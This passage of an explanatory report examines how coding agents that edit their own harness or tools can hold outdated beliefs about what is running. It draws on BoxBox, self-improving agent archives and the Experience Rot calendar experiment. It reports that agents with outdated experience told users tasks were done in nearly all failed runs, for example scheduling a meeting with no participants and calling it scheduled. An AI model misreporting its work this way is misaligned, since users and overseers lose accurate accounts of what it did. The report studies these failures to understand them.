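The kernel checks the commit, loads the new code as a candidate runtime, and verifies that the candidate can run the task and take over its context. It then gives the candidate a copy of the agent's state, including the conversation. The old runtime stays connected to the terminal until the candidate has imported this copy. The kernel then hands the terminal to the candidate and lets the agent continue. If activation fails, the old runtime resumes with the original state.

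A new runtime remains provisional until the agent next requests a review. If the runtime faults before then, the kernel restores the last confirmed harness and opens a review of the fault. The agent gets a fresh terminal and keeps its project files, but loses anything that existed only in the old shell.

The review session runs on the old harness, so if the reviewer rewrites the shell tool and then runs a command, the old version of the tool executes it. The reviewer's default instructions are to validate a new ability "through its actual Target-facing path", meaning the path the task-solving agent will use. This is good advice because Feng and colleagues often found coding agents testing a substitute instead. But the new path is not live during the review, so the reviewer has to load the edited code separately to follow this advice.

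### The formula for the active harness

Tan and colleagues number the steps of the agent's work $k$ and write $H_k$ for the harness that is active at step $k$. The language model $\mathcal{M}$ never changes, and $\tau_k$ is the history of the task so far. At each step the agent chooses an action $a_k$, which is a tool call. In slightly simplified notation:

$$a_k \sim p(\cdot \mid \tau_k, H_k, \mathcal{M})$$

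The probabilities $p$ of the possible calls depend on the model, the history, and how the harness turns that history into the model's input. The agent can choose only calls that the active harness offers.

The harness then executes the call, which may change the environment, such as the project's files, and returns an observation. It adds the call and the observation to the history, which becomes $\tau_{k+1}$. The harness for the next step is

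$$H_{k+1} = \begin{cases} H'_k & \text{if the kernel activates the revision}\\ H_k & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $H'_k$ is the revised harness. If nobody has proposed a revision, the harness stays the same.

Suppose the search tool from the first section is part of this harness, and a review at step 40 raises its result limit from 10 to 50. The committed edit doesn't affect the agent until it is activated. If activation succeeds, $H_{41}$ is the revised harness and the next search can return up to 50 results. If it fails, $H_{41}$ equals $H_{40}$ and the limit is still 10, even though the latest commit sets it to 50.

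The formula has no term for the agent's beliefs about its harness, so they can affect the next action only through $p$. After a successful update, the history $\tau_{41}$ still contains every old list of ten results. If the revision adds or renames a tool, the set of available calls also changes, and the agent may notice the change from the new definitions. If the revision changes only how an existing call works, the agent can make the same call as before and get different behaviour.

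The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* has a similar formula for an agent's reusable configuration, in which a candidate replaces the old configuration if it is "accepted". This condition is weaker than BoxBox's, which counts an edit to the harness only once it is live. An agent can accept and commit an edit to a tool server while the server keeps running the old code.

Even this condition covers only the runtime that the kernel swaps. BoxBox deliberately keeps the agent's other processes alive, so a helper server that the agent started from its terminal before the update would still be running its old code. The agent might reasonably but wrongly assume that a successful harness update had refreshed everything.

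### What the resumed agent is told

The reviewer can leave the agent a short note on how to use new capabilities and how to continue the task. The kernel preserves this note across the update, and the resumed agent is prompted to read it before continuing. Even after a technically perfect hot reload, most of the agent's conversation would still come from before the change, and the note addresses this problem.

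Tool descriptions also need to match the code. In one task, an agent was trying to speed up Clippy, a program that checks Rust code. The agent's command tool often returned before a build had finished, so the agent made extra model calls just to keep waiting. A reviewer changed the tool to wait up to 180 seconds by itself. The tool's description had told the agent to wait by sending empty keystrokes, and the reviewer rewrote it so that the agent would do this only for longer commands. If the reviewer had changed only the code, the old description would have encouraged the agent to keep sending empty keystrokes. The kernel's checks would probably have accepted that change, because they test whether a candidate loads and can take over the task.

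At least some agents did use their new tools. In a run on the music synthesiser FluidSynth, a review added a tool called `benchmark_matrix` to compare several builds. The agent then used it for six repeated renderings and for later comparisons. In another run, an agent working on a compiler measured an apparent improvement of 9.4%, which disappeared when the agent alternated runs of the old and new code. The next review built this comparison into the agent's measuring tool, and the agent used it to reject several later changes. These are selected examples, so they show that agents can pick up a change to their harness but not how often they miss one.

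A failed update is the harder case. Suppose the reviewer's note recommends a new tool, but the candidate runtime does not load. The old runtime resumes, and if the note is still there, it describes a tool the agent does not have. Tan and colleagues do not specify whether the kernel then withdraws or corrects the note.

They also do not report how many updates failed or how often the kernel restored an old runtime. The 620 updates they classify by type were all successful activations. Readers cannot infer the number of failures or restorations from the number of reviews, because a review may end without any change. In the FluidSynth run, for example, the first and fourth reviews did not change the harness.

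### The speedups and what they measure

To test BoxBox, Tan and colleagues built PerfRace, a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent makes an existing software project run faster. One task is to reduce the time that a C compiler takes to compile the database SQLite. The agent can submit its code to an external judge at any time. The judge runs the code in a separate container, checks that the results are still correct, and calculates a score by dividing the original running time by the new one. A score of 2 means the project runs twice as fast. Incorrect submissions score zero, and the agent keeps its best score.

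The final comparison used 50 of the tasks. Each method had three runs per task and four hours per run, including reviews and judging. All the methods used GPT-5.6 Luna and started from the same harness.

| Method | When the harness changes | Speedup after four hours | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Harness | Never | 1.44 | $23.22 |
| Harness Evolution | Beforehand, using other tasks | 1.28 | $24.56 |
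| Harness Scaling | Between attempts at the same task | 1.54 | $12.98 |
| BoxBox | During the task, when the agent asks | 1.70 | $16.43 |

The most relevant comparison is with Harness Scaling, which keeps the agent's progress on the project but begins a new session after each revision. Its agent has no old conversation to mislead it, but it also loses what the conversation contained and may have to repeat experiments. BoxBox keeps those findings at the risk of outdated memories, and it produced faster software.

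The two methods also differ in who decides when to revise, so the gap between 1.54 and 1.70 can't be attributed solely to keeping the conversation. In a smaller test on 14 tasks, BoxBox reached a speedup of 1.58 with the agent choosing when to revise and 1.51 with reviews every 30 minutes. Limiting which parts of the harness a review could edit reduced the speedup further, to 1.35.

None of these figures measures the accuracy of the agent's self-model. If an agent kept waiting manually after its command tool could do so automatically, it would waste some model calls but might still find the same improvements to the project. An agent could also know exactly which harness was running and have no good ideas for speeding up a compiler.

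In one failed run, an agent acted on a wrong idea of its own harness. Harness Evolution had added a check that blocked submissions without evidence of a real speedup. On a task involving Mirage, a virtual terminal for coding agents, the agent put its evidence in the project's repository, but the check looked in the parent folder. The agent kept repairing the evidence in the same place, and the harness blocked 473 submission requests over about 3 hours and 46 minutes.

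Judging by these repairs, the agent believed that the check was reading the repository. It misunderstood how the current harness worked, but its self-model was not stale. The harness had not changed during the run, and the agent's belief did not match any earlier version it had used.

### Successors that start afresh

BoxBox has to move a conversation from one runtime to another because it changes the harness during a task. Other designs avoid this by having the agent edit a copy of itself, which then starts work as a new agent. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes two earlier systems of this kind. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) improved its performance by reworking its own code with basic file-editing tools. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a growing archive of agent variants and repeatedly picks one to produce the next. The paper's own system extends a successor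 of the Darwin Gödel Machine that changed how variants are chosen for testing or editing.

They write the basic step as

$$a' \leftarrow \Phi(a, E),$$

where $a$ is the parent agent, $E$ is a set of records of its work on earlier tasks, $\Phi$ is the editing process, and $a'$ is the resulting child. The archive keeps both. When the system later tests the child on a task, it runs the child's code, so nobody has to replace part of a running program.

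This makes a stale self-model much less likely. The parent keeps using its old tools while it edits, and the child starts with the new ones and without the parent's conversation. The parent could still make a mistake if it changed its file-editing tool and expected its next edit to use the new code.

Earlier systems typically based each edit on one failed attempt by the agent being edited. Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine can also show the agent how a variant from another branch of the archive handled the same task. That variant may have had different tools, so the record can describe abilities the agent lacks. The system prompts the agent to work out what helped and build an equivalent into its own code, rather than copying the variant's code. This at least requires the agent to look at what its own code contains.

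Repeated edits to the harness, with the model held fixed, raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on the coding benchmark Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. As with BoxBox, the score measures performance, but the gain also shows how much an agent's behaviour can depend on which version of its harness is running.

### Tools written during a task

Live-SWE-agent, which builds its own editing and search tools while it works on a software issue, falls between these designs. The agent keeps its conversation and control loop, and only its set of tools grows. If a tool is a command-line script, an edit to it takes effect at the next call, without a kernel or a restart.

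The agent can still lose track of its files. If it writes an improved search script under a new name and then mistakenly calls the old name, the old script runs. A check for outdated processes would not find a problem, because each process matches its file.

### Swapping one part of a running program

DeepSeek Harness, by contrast, can add a package to a program that is already running. In *A Programming Paradigm for Spatiotemporal Composability*, Shi, Zhang and Cui (2026) of Peking University and DeepSeek-AI examine what a system needs to add, remove and replace parts while it runs. They implement their paradigm in a framework called Cordis.

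The usual alternative is a restart, which they consider too crude for an agent that modifies itself often. Each restart discards the state in memory and interrupts work in progress, and a faulty change can disable the process needed for recovery. Ordinary plugin systems also depend on restarts. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, disabling an extension that has already run code requires restarting the process that hosts all the extensions, and 87 of the 100 most popular extensions contain such code.

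To remove a part safely, the system has to undo every change the part made to the rest of the program. Cordis therefore stores an inverse operation for each change. For example, if a tool added an entry to a list of available commands, removing the tool also removes that entry. Otherwise, the list could still include a command that no longer exists.

The system also has to handle the parts that depend on the one being replaced. Shi and colleagues warn that a naive replacement can break them silently. In Cordis, each component declares what it needs, and the system activates or deactivates it when one of those needs changes. This should help with the stale references that mckicad's developer gave as a reason for not reloading Python modules. For example, a drawing component that declared that it needed the pin-lookup function would stop when that function was removed and restart with the replacement,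 instead of keeping the old copy.

All of this manages software components, but the language model's conversation is harder to clean up. Removing a tool leaves behind the text about it and any conclusions the model drew from its results. An agent on a well-designed live-swap system could therefore have an outdated idea of what its program does, even if the program itself is consistent.

### How often agents edit their own tools

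An agent has to make an edit before it can be wrong about whether that edit is live. The best available figures on how often agents make edits come from *El Agente Forjador* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system where coding agents write the Python tools they need to solve problems in quantum chemistry and quantum dynamics. One agent session plans the tools, another writes and tests them, a third uses them to solve the problem, and a fourth evaluates the solution. If the fourth session finds something missing, the system repeats the process, up to a maximum of five iterations.

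The session that solves the problem may also edit the tools. Zhang and colleagues expected this to happen often, but it turned out to be rare for some models. They counted the iterations with at least one edit to an existing tool, first when agents had to create their own tools for each problem and then when they received a ready-made set that Claude Opus 4.6 had built:

| Model | Agents created their own tools | Agents received ready-made tools |
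|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 17 of 133 (12.8%) | 4 of 122 (3.3%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 84 (6.0%) | 0 of 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 of 81 (1.2%) | 0 of 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 of 98 (12.2%) | 4 of 102 (3.9%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20 of 144 (13.9%) | 0 of 112 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to the quality of the first drafts, because an agent whose tools work has little reason to edit them. In the first condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 also wrote entirely new tools in about 30% of the iterations, while the two Claude models never did.

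These percentages show how often the agents were exposed to possible version errors, not how often they made them. An iteration can contain several edits and many tool calls, and nobody recorded what the agents believed about the tools afterwards. The design also makes version errors fairly unlikely. The agent writes scripts that import the tools and runs each script as a new process or as a job on a computing cluster, so an edit should take effect the next time a script starts. The main risk is that a long simulation started before an edit will keep running the old code, and the agent could mistake its results for a test of the new version.

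Agents have occasion to edit their own tools or scaffolding much more often in some systems than in others. BoxBox invites the agent to revise its harness, and 92% of its runs had between three and six reviews. Agents in *El Agente Forjador* edited a tool only when they found a reason to. The two systems could therefore have the same error rate per edit but very different numbers of errors per task.

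### Tools that run but give wrong answers

An agent may know which version of a tool is running and still be wrong to trust it. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) tested this in *Beyond Task Completion* for tools written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They gave the model sequences of eleven tasks, such as decoding an unfamiliar binary format or fitting a curve, and let it keep its tools for later tasks in the same sequence. They then ran each tool on 10 to 22 inputs the model had not seen.

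Of the 222 tools, 215 (96.8%) got every one of these inputs wrong. The experiment compared three procedures for creating tools. When the model wrote tools in one go, all 119 failed on every input. When it had to diagnose and rewrite its code, all 19 did. When it first decided whether it needed a tool, 77 of 84 did. Yet the agents still completed about a third of the tasks that had a reliable check. A tool can work on the agent's current input but fail on others of the same kind.

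A failure rate this high could mean that the tests were unfair. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy respond that hand-written programs passed all of them, and that one tool by the same model, which checked records against a set of rules, passed every test in three separate runs. The tests were therefore possible to pass, but some could still have required an output format that the programmers knew and the model had no way of knowing.

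The 222 tools also come from three repetitions of the same eight sequences, often with similar outcomes, so they are not independent results. A stronger model might do much better, although in a separate trial with a larger Claude model, one tool failed on every unseen input even though the agent completed 95% of the tasks in that sequence. The finding is good evidence that task completion is a poor indicator of a tool's quality, but it doesn't establish 96.8% as a general failure rate for tools that agents write.

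It also does not measure how often self-models are stale. Suppose an agent writes a decoder, the harness runs exactly that decoder, and the agent wrongly believes the decoder handles the whole format. The agent knows which version is running but overestimates how well it works. In the notation of the first section, $B = H$, so the case does not count toward the error rate $E$, even if the decoder fails on every other input. A restart would not fix the problem, but rewriting the decoder might.

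The two errors can still hide each other, as they may have done with mckicad's pin fix. If both versions give wrong answers, the agent can identify the running version from an output only if it knows how their wrong answers differ. With tools as poor as those in this experiment, checking a tool's output would be a weak test of its version.

### Agents that do not load or follow an updated harness

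An agent can also have an up-to-date harness and not use it. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, studied this by separating the model that revises the harness from the model that works with it. They paired seven models in these two roles on three benchmarks for software repair, tool use and other practical tasks. The revisions changed written procedures called skills and, on one benchmark, prompts and memories, but not the tools' code.

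The choice of model to write the revisions made surprisingly little difference. On each benchmark, the average gains from the best and worst revisers differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. In one data-processing task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills with the same sequence of steps, and either skill raised the score of an agent running on Opus from 0.67 to 1.

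The model that used the harness mattered more. On the software-repair benchmark, revised harnesses raised the success rate of Qwen3-235B by up to 19.3 percentage points, but that of the weaker Qwen3-32B by only 4.4 and that of Opus by only 2.6. Opus was already doing well, so it had less room to improve. Qwen3-32B had plenty of room to improve but loaded the revised skills only 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. Weak models also followed the skills they did load less and less as the task went on, and this decline was more than four times as steep as for strong models.

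Lin and colleagues call the failure to load a skill an "activation" failure. In this report's terms, the new skill was already active, because the harness would have supplied the current text if the agent had requested it.

These agents met the revised harness at the start of a new task, so an old conversation is unlikely to explain why they worked as if nobody had revised it, even though this can look like a stale self-model. Tests in which the harness changes during a task would therefore need a comparison group of agents that start with the new version. If Qwen3-32B ignores a new procedure in three out of four cases even when it starts with the new version, most of its failures to use the procedure after a mid-task change may have nothing to do with remembering the old version.

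## An experiment on agents that learned a tool before it changed

Testing whether agents misuse a changed tool because they remember the old one requires a comparison group that never used the old one. Xu and colleagues included such a group in their *Experience Rot* experiment. Agents learned to use a small service, one detail of the service changed without notice, and then both these agents and newcomers attempted the same task.

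### A calendar that renames a field

The experiment used a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions. In the calendar, an event's participants go in a field named `attendees` in version A and `guests` in version B.

In one run, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scheduled an event for Frank and Paul on version A of the calendar, correctly listing them in `attendees`. After the calendar switched to version B, the user asked for a 60-minute "Security Review" with Grace and Erin. The tool definition now listed `guests`, but the agent used `attendees` again. The calendar ignored the unknown field, returned a message that the request was accepted, and stored an event with no participants. The agent told the user that it had scheduled the event. In another run without the earlier task, the same model used `guests` and succeeded.

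In this experiment, the running program and its definition were both current, and only the agent's memory was out of date. In the mckicad and Cursor cases, an old process or an old tool list may have caused the problem.

Some of the other changes also appear in the tool definition, such as when an event's end time becomes a duration, or the priority labels "urgent" to "low" become "p0" to "p3". The rest change what a number means but not the definition, so that priority 4 goes from lowest to highest, or day 0 from Monday to Sunday.

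The agent can always search the service's current documentation and read back what the service has stored. Xu and colleagues varied how complete the documentation was. The complete version gives the fields, the allowed values and their meanings, while the incomplete version gives only a range, such as "priority is an integer from 1 to 4".

The experiment tested each final task under three conditions. Agents with valid experience had done a similar task on the same version of the tool, agents with out-of-date experience had done a similar task on the other version, and the rest had no experience. The experiment tested every change in both directions, with each version serving as the old one in turn. An earlier task counted only if the agent had completed it correctly.

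The experiment tested six models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. The researchers excluded 136 of 12,624 episodes, nearly all because the agent never succeeded at the earlier task. They registered predictions in advance for most conditions with complete documentation, but none for conditions with incomplete documentation. All of the registered predictions held.

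### How often the agents succeeded

| Documentation | What changed | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Meaning of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete | Field or value, listed only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete | Field or value, listed in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete | Meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |

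The 63% in the first row depends on how many of the services follow common conventions, because newcomers with incomplete documentation had to guess what a number meant and guessed the usual convention. They always succeeded when the calendar counted an event's length in minutes, but only 17% of the time when it counted in seconds.

The experienced agents in that row also had a reasonable excuse. The user's earlier request had explained what the numbers meant, and neither the definition nor the documentation contradicted it afterwards, so the agents could discover the change only by reading back the result. They had no such excuse when the documentation was complete, because the right answer was already in their input or they could find it with one search.

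The agents rarely reported these failures in their final messages. When the documentation was complete, they said the task was done in 347 of the 348 failed runs with out-of-date experience. When it was incomplete, they said so in 405 of 438, and they told the user that the change had not taken effect in only 12. Xu and colleagues classified the messages by keywords, so a few may be in the wrong category, but this is very unlikely to change the overall result.

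### What experience changed in the agents' behaviour

Agents new to the tool searched the documentation before their first write in every run where only the documentation listed the fields, and in 70% of runs where the meaning of a number had changed. At most 6% of agents with experience of the tool did so, whether or not that experience was still valid.

One successful call was enough to make agents repeat an old field after the tool changed. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks where the field name or structure later changed, the agent had never opened the documentation, so the conversation contained no outdated manual. The agents still repeated the old field in 61% of these runs.

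The outcome of a run then depended almost entirely on whether the agent read back the result after writing. In the runs with complete documentation and fully specified tool definitions, 184 agents wrote in the old form and did not read back the result, and 183 of them failed. Another 97 wrote in the old form but read back the result, and 94 of them noticed and corrected the error.

Whether a model read back after writing explains most of the difference in success rates between models. Qwen3.8-Flash began with the old form in 88% of these runs, but it read back after every write and always succeeded. MiniMax-M3 began with the old form in 95%, never read back, and succeeded in 5%. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks might conclude that Qwen3.8-Flash had known about the change, even though its first calls were outdated nearly as often as MiniMax-M3's. The first call is therefore better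 evidence of a stale self-model than task completion.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already described the underlying tendency in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. They studied agents that retrieve records of past tasks, mostly using the older model GPT-4o-mini. They found that the more closely a new task resembled the task in the retrieved record, the more closely the agent's output resembled the recorded output. They called this "experience-following".

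Their remedy was to filter what goes into memory. An agent that answers questions about health records got 13.0% right when it stored every past attempt, 16.9% with a fixed set of examples, and 38.9% when it stored only attempts that matched the known answer. This filter would not have helped the calendar agent, because its record of using `attendees` was correct when it was made and would have passed.

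Xiong and colleagues also tested deleting records that had proved unhelpful in later tasks. This could eventually remove an outdated call, but only if something other than the agent's own report reveals the failures.

### More practice and other forms of memory

More practice lowered the success rate of agents with out-of-date experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten. The rate stayed between 97% and 100% for agents with valid experience. After ten tasks, none of the agents with out-of-date experience looked anything up before writing.

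In these tests, the earlier task was still in the conversation, but the agent did not need it. Xu and colleagues therefore also ran tasks that depended on it. For example, a user calls two people "my review panel" during the first task and later asks for a meeting with the review panel. Without the earlier task in the conversation, agents succeeded on these tasks 3% to 10% of the time.

| Where the agent kept its experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
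|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 100% | 47% |
| Memory file the agent wrote | 99% | 72% |
| Three retrieved entries from that file | 96% | 76% |
| Reusable script with a note | 91% | 61% |

Agents nearly always carried over the right people or other details, but the old way of passing them to the service failed. Between 60% and 73% of the memory files recorded the old field or value.

Agents that worked from notes searched the documentation in 24% to 34% of runs, compared with 2% for agents that still had the conversation. They may have searched more because a note leaves out the exact call and the agent has to look it up, and this searching may be why they did better. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

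This does not make written notes safer in general. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, found that agents did better when they stored only records of what had happened and worked out fresh guidance for each task than when they also stored rules and summaries. Mistaken rules kept producing new mistakes, which went into the next set of rules. That paper dealt with faulty conclusions, while the calendar agents' notes accurately described a service that no longer existed. Fresh guidance based on old records of `attendees` would presumably still be to use `attendees`.

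### Remedies and what they cost

Xu and colleagues tested several ways to help agents whose experience was out of date. The figures below are for complete documentation. For comparison, agents with valid experience needed 2.9 model calls per task.

| Addition | Success | Model calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 |
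| The same instruction, in the task message | 99% | 3.7 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 |
| The documentation itself, in the task message | 99% | 2.9 |
| Each write returns the stored object | 79% | 4.6 |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 |

Telling agents to read the documentation had different effects depending on where the instruction appeared. Every agent searched when the instruction was in the task message. When it was in the system prompt, which applies to the whole conversation, 98% of agents followed it during the earlier task but only 4% did during the final one, and success fell below the level with no instruction.

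A likely reason is that these agents had read the old documentation and thought they didn't need to read it again. One GLM-5.3-Flash agent wrote, "I already know the format from the previous search." If so, the instruction backfired by giving agents an authoritative source for the outdated form.

Reading the documentation helps only if it contains the answer. With incomplete documentation, the instruction in the task message again made every agent search, but success was 25%, barely above the 23% without it. When the tool had not changed and the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction raised the number of model calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of input text by 40%.

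Reading back the result works in both settings. With incomplete documentation, it raised success from 23% to 69%, but the agents made 10.6 calls per task, compared with 3.1 for agents with valid experience. They still used the old form first and then had to find and repair the error. Repairing it afterward is acceptable for a calendar entry but would be too late for a sent email or an erased file.

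Agents also copy checks they have seen before. When the researchers replaced the history of the agent's own earlier task with a hand-written one that ended by reading back the event, 84% of agents read back their next write and 88% succeeded. When the hand-written history left out that step, 58% succeeded. An experiment that uses invented histories containing such checks can therefore make agents look much more careful than they are.

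The software could also reject any call that does not fit the tool's current definition. Xu and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. The closest evidence is from Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy's *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026). They renamed arguments, added misleading examples to descriptions and put similar tools beside the right one, then had a program check each call against the current definition. If a call was invalid, the model received the specific errors and a chance to repair it.

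For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, this raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3% on one benchmark and from 58.0% to 80.5% on another. The repairs increased token use by 33% and 47%, respectively. Letting the model try again without the check helped much less. These agents had no earlier experience of the tools, so the result doesn't show whether the check can correct habits learned before a tool changed.

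Such a check would catch `attendees` in a definition that allows only `guests`. It would miss a reversed priority scale, because 4 is valid in both versions.

### Knowing that a version has changed

The update notice raised success by only four percentage points. It included the service's new version number and the sentence "The service was updated on 2026-03-01; see the reference documentation for details." With the notice, 76% of agents still began with the old form, compared with 80% without it, and only 7% looked at the documentation first.

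An agent can read this notice, correctly believe that version 2.3 is running, and still assume that it accepts `attendees`, because the notice names the version without describing it. If an experimenter asked which version was running, the agent would answer correctly but still use the wrong field in its next call. It would be better to ask which field the calendar will read the participants from.

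The poor result may also be partly due to where the notice appeared. Xu and colleagues attached it to the tool descriptions, where even the full documentation raised success only to 55%. They did not try putting the notice in the task message, so the experiment does not show whether it would help there.

Even when the tool definition listed the new fields or values, about half the agents with out-of-date experience still failed.

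Agents most clearly failed to act on information they had when each write returned the stored object. An agent that wrote `attendees` got back an event with an empty list of participants. This prompted many agents to correct themselves, but 77 runs still failed. In 59 of these, the agent received an object showing the wrong result and did not write again.

*Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026), by contrast, tested agents with outdated procedures on controlled web tasks and found no predefined signs of interference from the old procedure in 32 trials. The tasks were short, and each supplied explicit and sufficient evidence about the current situation. This fits the 99% success that Xu and colleagues found when the documentation was in the task message. Outdated memory seems to do less harm when the request contains the current information, though an occasional failure could easily go unseen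 in 32 trials.

### Stronger models

None of the six models in *Experience Rot* was among the strongest available in November 2026. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including several of the strongest, on a related problem. Its benchmark has 352 tasks in 18 simulated applications, such as a cinema booking system. At certain points, something changes without notice, such as the location of a folder, a rule, or the tool an operation requires.

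Each task starts a new conversation, but agents can keep notes and skills from earlier tasks. They have too few lookups and actions to rediscover everything each time. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Average without experience | Average with experience | First task after a change, with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22.4 | 73.4 | 42.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.9 | 77.5 | 42.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.9 | 75.0 | 46.8 |
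| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.9 | 81.1 | 50.4 |

GLM-5.3-Flash took part in both experiments. The three stronger models lost about as much as it did after a change, so greater ability does not seem to remove the problem. But some of the loss is unavoidable, because even a careful agent has to spend part of its budget finding out what changed. No group had valid experience on the same tasks, so the effect of outdated notes can't be separated from the difficulty of the tasks.

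Partly outdated experience was probably still better than none here, since even the scores just after a change were well above the averages without experience. Agents without experience usually failed in these applications, so they had more to gain from it than in Xu and colleagues' calendar, where newcomers could find the right field in one search.

The agents were also slow to correct their notes. Huang and colleagues followed 487 cases in which an agent had recorded the relevant facts correctly before a change. The notes contained 21% of the replacement facts after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The delay was partly because some tasks did not reveal the new facts immediately.

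*SWE-Shift* (2026) reports a worse result for coding agents. All 17 systems tested, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scored 0.00% on a group of tasks in which a tool, its schema or the session's rules change after work has begun, so that earlier calls no longer work. To pass, an agent must find the current interface without disturbing unrelated parts of the session. These scores show that the tasks are very hard, but not how much of the difficulty comes from agents' memory of the old interface.

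### Records from earlier versions of a shop

Two other benchmarks change tools on a larger scale. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, which generates successive versions of a simulated online shop. It adds a feature, such as alerts about competitors' prices, then adds shortcuts between existing data, and finally removes something. Fifty such sequences give 200 versions.

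Agents worked with no record of earlier versions, with full records of earlier interactions, or with written summaries of those interactions. The table shows the average share of task steps they completed across all versions, with the average number of tool calls in brackets.

| Model | No earlier records | Full records | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9% (14.1) | 60.6% (11.4) | 58.5% (11.7) |
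| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.5% (4.9) | 49.5% (4.7) | 45.8% (9.9) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.0% (6.9) | 53.9% (9.0) | 56.6% (12.1) |
| Qwen3-235B | 51.1% (9.5) | 47.6% (7.4) | 45.0% (8.1) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.9% (4.2) | 42.6% (3.8) | 44.6% (4.0) |

With full records, four of the five models made fewer tool calls, but only two completed more steps. The calendar agents similarly skipped a lookup but made more errors. But the effects are small and inconsistent, and DeepSeek-V3.2 benefited from both kinds of record.

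Li and colleagues also classified the failures of Claude Opus 4.5. When given summaries, the agent more often told users it could not do something that an available tool could do. Li and colleagues suggest that the summaries had given it outdated beliefs about which tools existed, which would be a stale self-model. This explanation is plausible because a summary might list a feature as missing that a later version adds.

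But the increase was especially clear in the original version of the shop, where outdated beliefs cannot explain it because there was no earlier version to remember. The overall scores have a similar problem. On the original version, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 52.9% of steps without records and 68.1% in the condition with full records, although no earlier records should have existed. If this difference is due to chance, then chance can produce differences larger than any of the effects in the table.

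### Tools that change when the agent has no memory of them

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise the code of 123 real MCP servers in up to five rounds. The revisions added, altered or removed tools and arguments, or reworded their descriptions. Twelve models then attempted the same 201 tasks on the original and revised servers, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10.

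GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24, a decline of 13.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 7.22 to 6.18, or 14.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 7.15 to 6.77. Each agent began with the current tool descriptions and no record of the earlier version, so these declines don't measure the harm done by outdated experience.

Some of the revised tools were simply harder to use. One revision added minimum and maximum prices to a search for train tickets. GPT-5.4 set both to zero and found no trains.

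The choice of tasks may also have contributed to the decline. The researchers kept tasks that agents could solve on the original servers, so scores were likely to fall on any other version. Their check with real software supports this explanation. GPT-5.4's score fell from 7.56 to 6.63 when they switched from current servers to historical versions, about as large a drop as newer tools caused.

Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 a memory of useful workflows, which raised its score on the most heavily revised servers from 6.24 to 6.71. They do not say which version those workflows came from, so the gain does not show that experience with an older version helps.

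*MCPEvol-Bench* gives better evidence of how often agents will encounter changed tools. Across 515 servers with published histories, later releases modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

### Would agents make the same mistake with their own edits?

In all these experiments, someone other than the agent changed the tools. An agent that renames `attendees` to `guests` in its own calendar tool has written the new name itself, and the edit is in its conversation. This is more specific than an update notice and may well prevent some errors. But a tool definition that listed `guests` was just as specific, and about half the agents failed anyway. The agent's edit might also be far back in a long conversation, after dozens of successful calls with the old field and with no later mention of the new one.

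The change in *Experience Rot* had also always taken effect by the final task, so the old form was always wrong. An agent's own edit may not take effect until a restart. Until then, an agent that repeats its old call out of habit succeeds, while one that trusts its edit sends `guests` to a program that still expects `attendees`. The experiment therefore applies only to edits that have taken effect.

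Even for live edits, the experiment's figures do not measure how often the agents held false beliefs, because nobody asked the agents before they wrote what they thought the service would accept.

The services were small and synthetic, but real ones often accept undeclared arguments silently too. Xu and colleagues cite a test of five production interfaces in which four ignored such an argument without an error. An agent that writes its own tools can partly control whether this happens. If its Python function lists `guests` as a named argument, a call with `attendees` stops with an error. If the function accepts any fields and uses only certain ones, the same call can create another meeting with no guests.

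## Notes, skills and instruction files that describe an older version

In the calendar experiment, most notes that agents wrote for themselves recorded the old field or value. Notes and skills remain after a conversation ends, as do instruction files, which hold guidance for every session. All three can describe a tool or rule that has since changed.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes how such text steers an agent as a loop of writing, managing and reading. In slightly simplified notation, the agent's action at step $t$ is

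$$a_t = \pi\big(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $M_t$ is the memory, $R$ picks out the relevant part of it, $g_t$ is the agent's goals and $\pi$ is the way the model chooses an action. The memory then changes to

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t)$$

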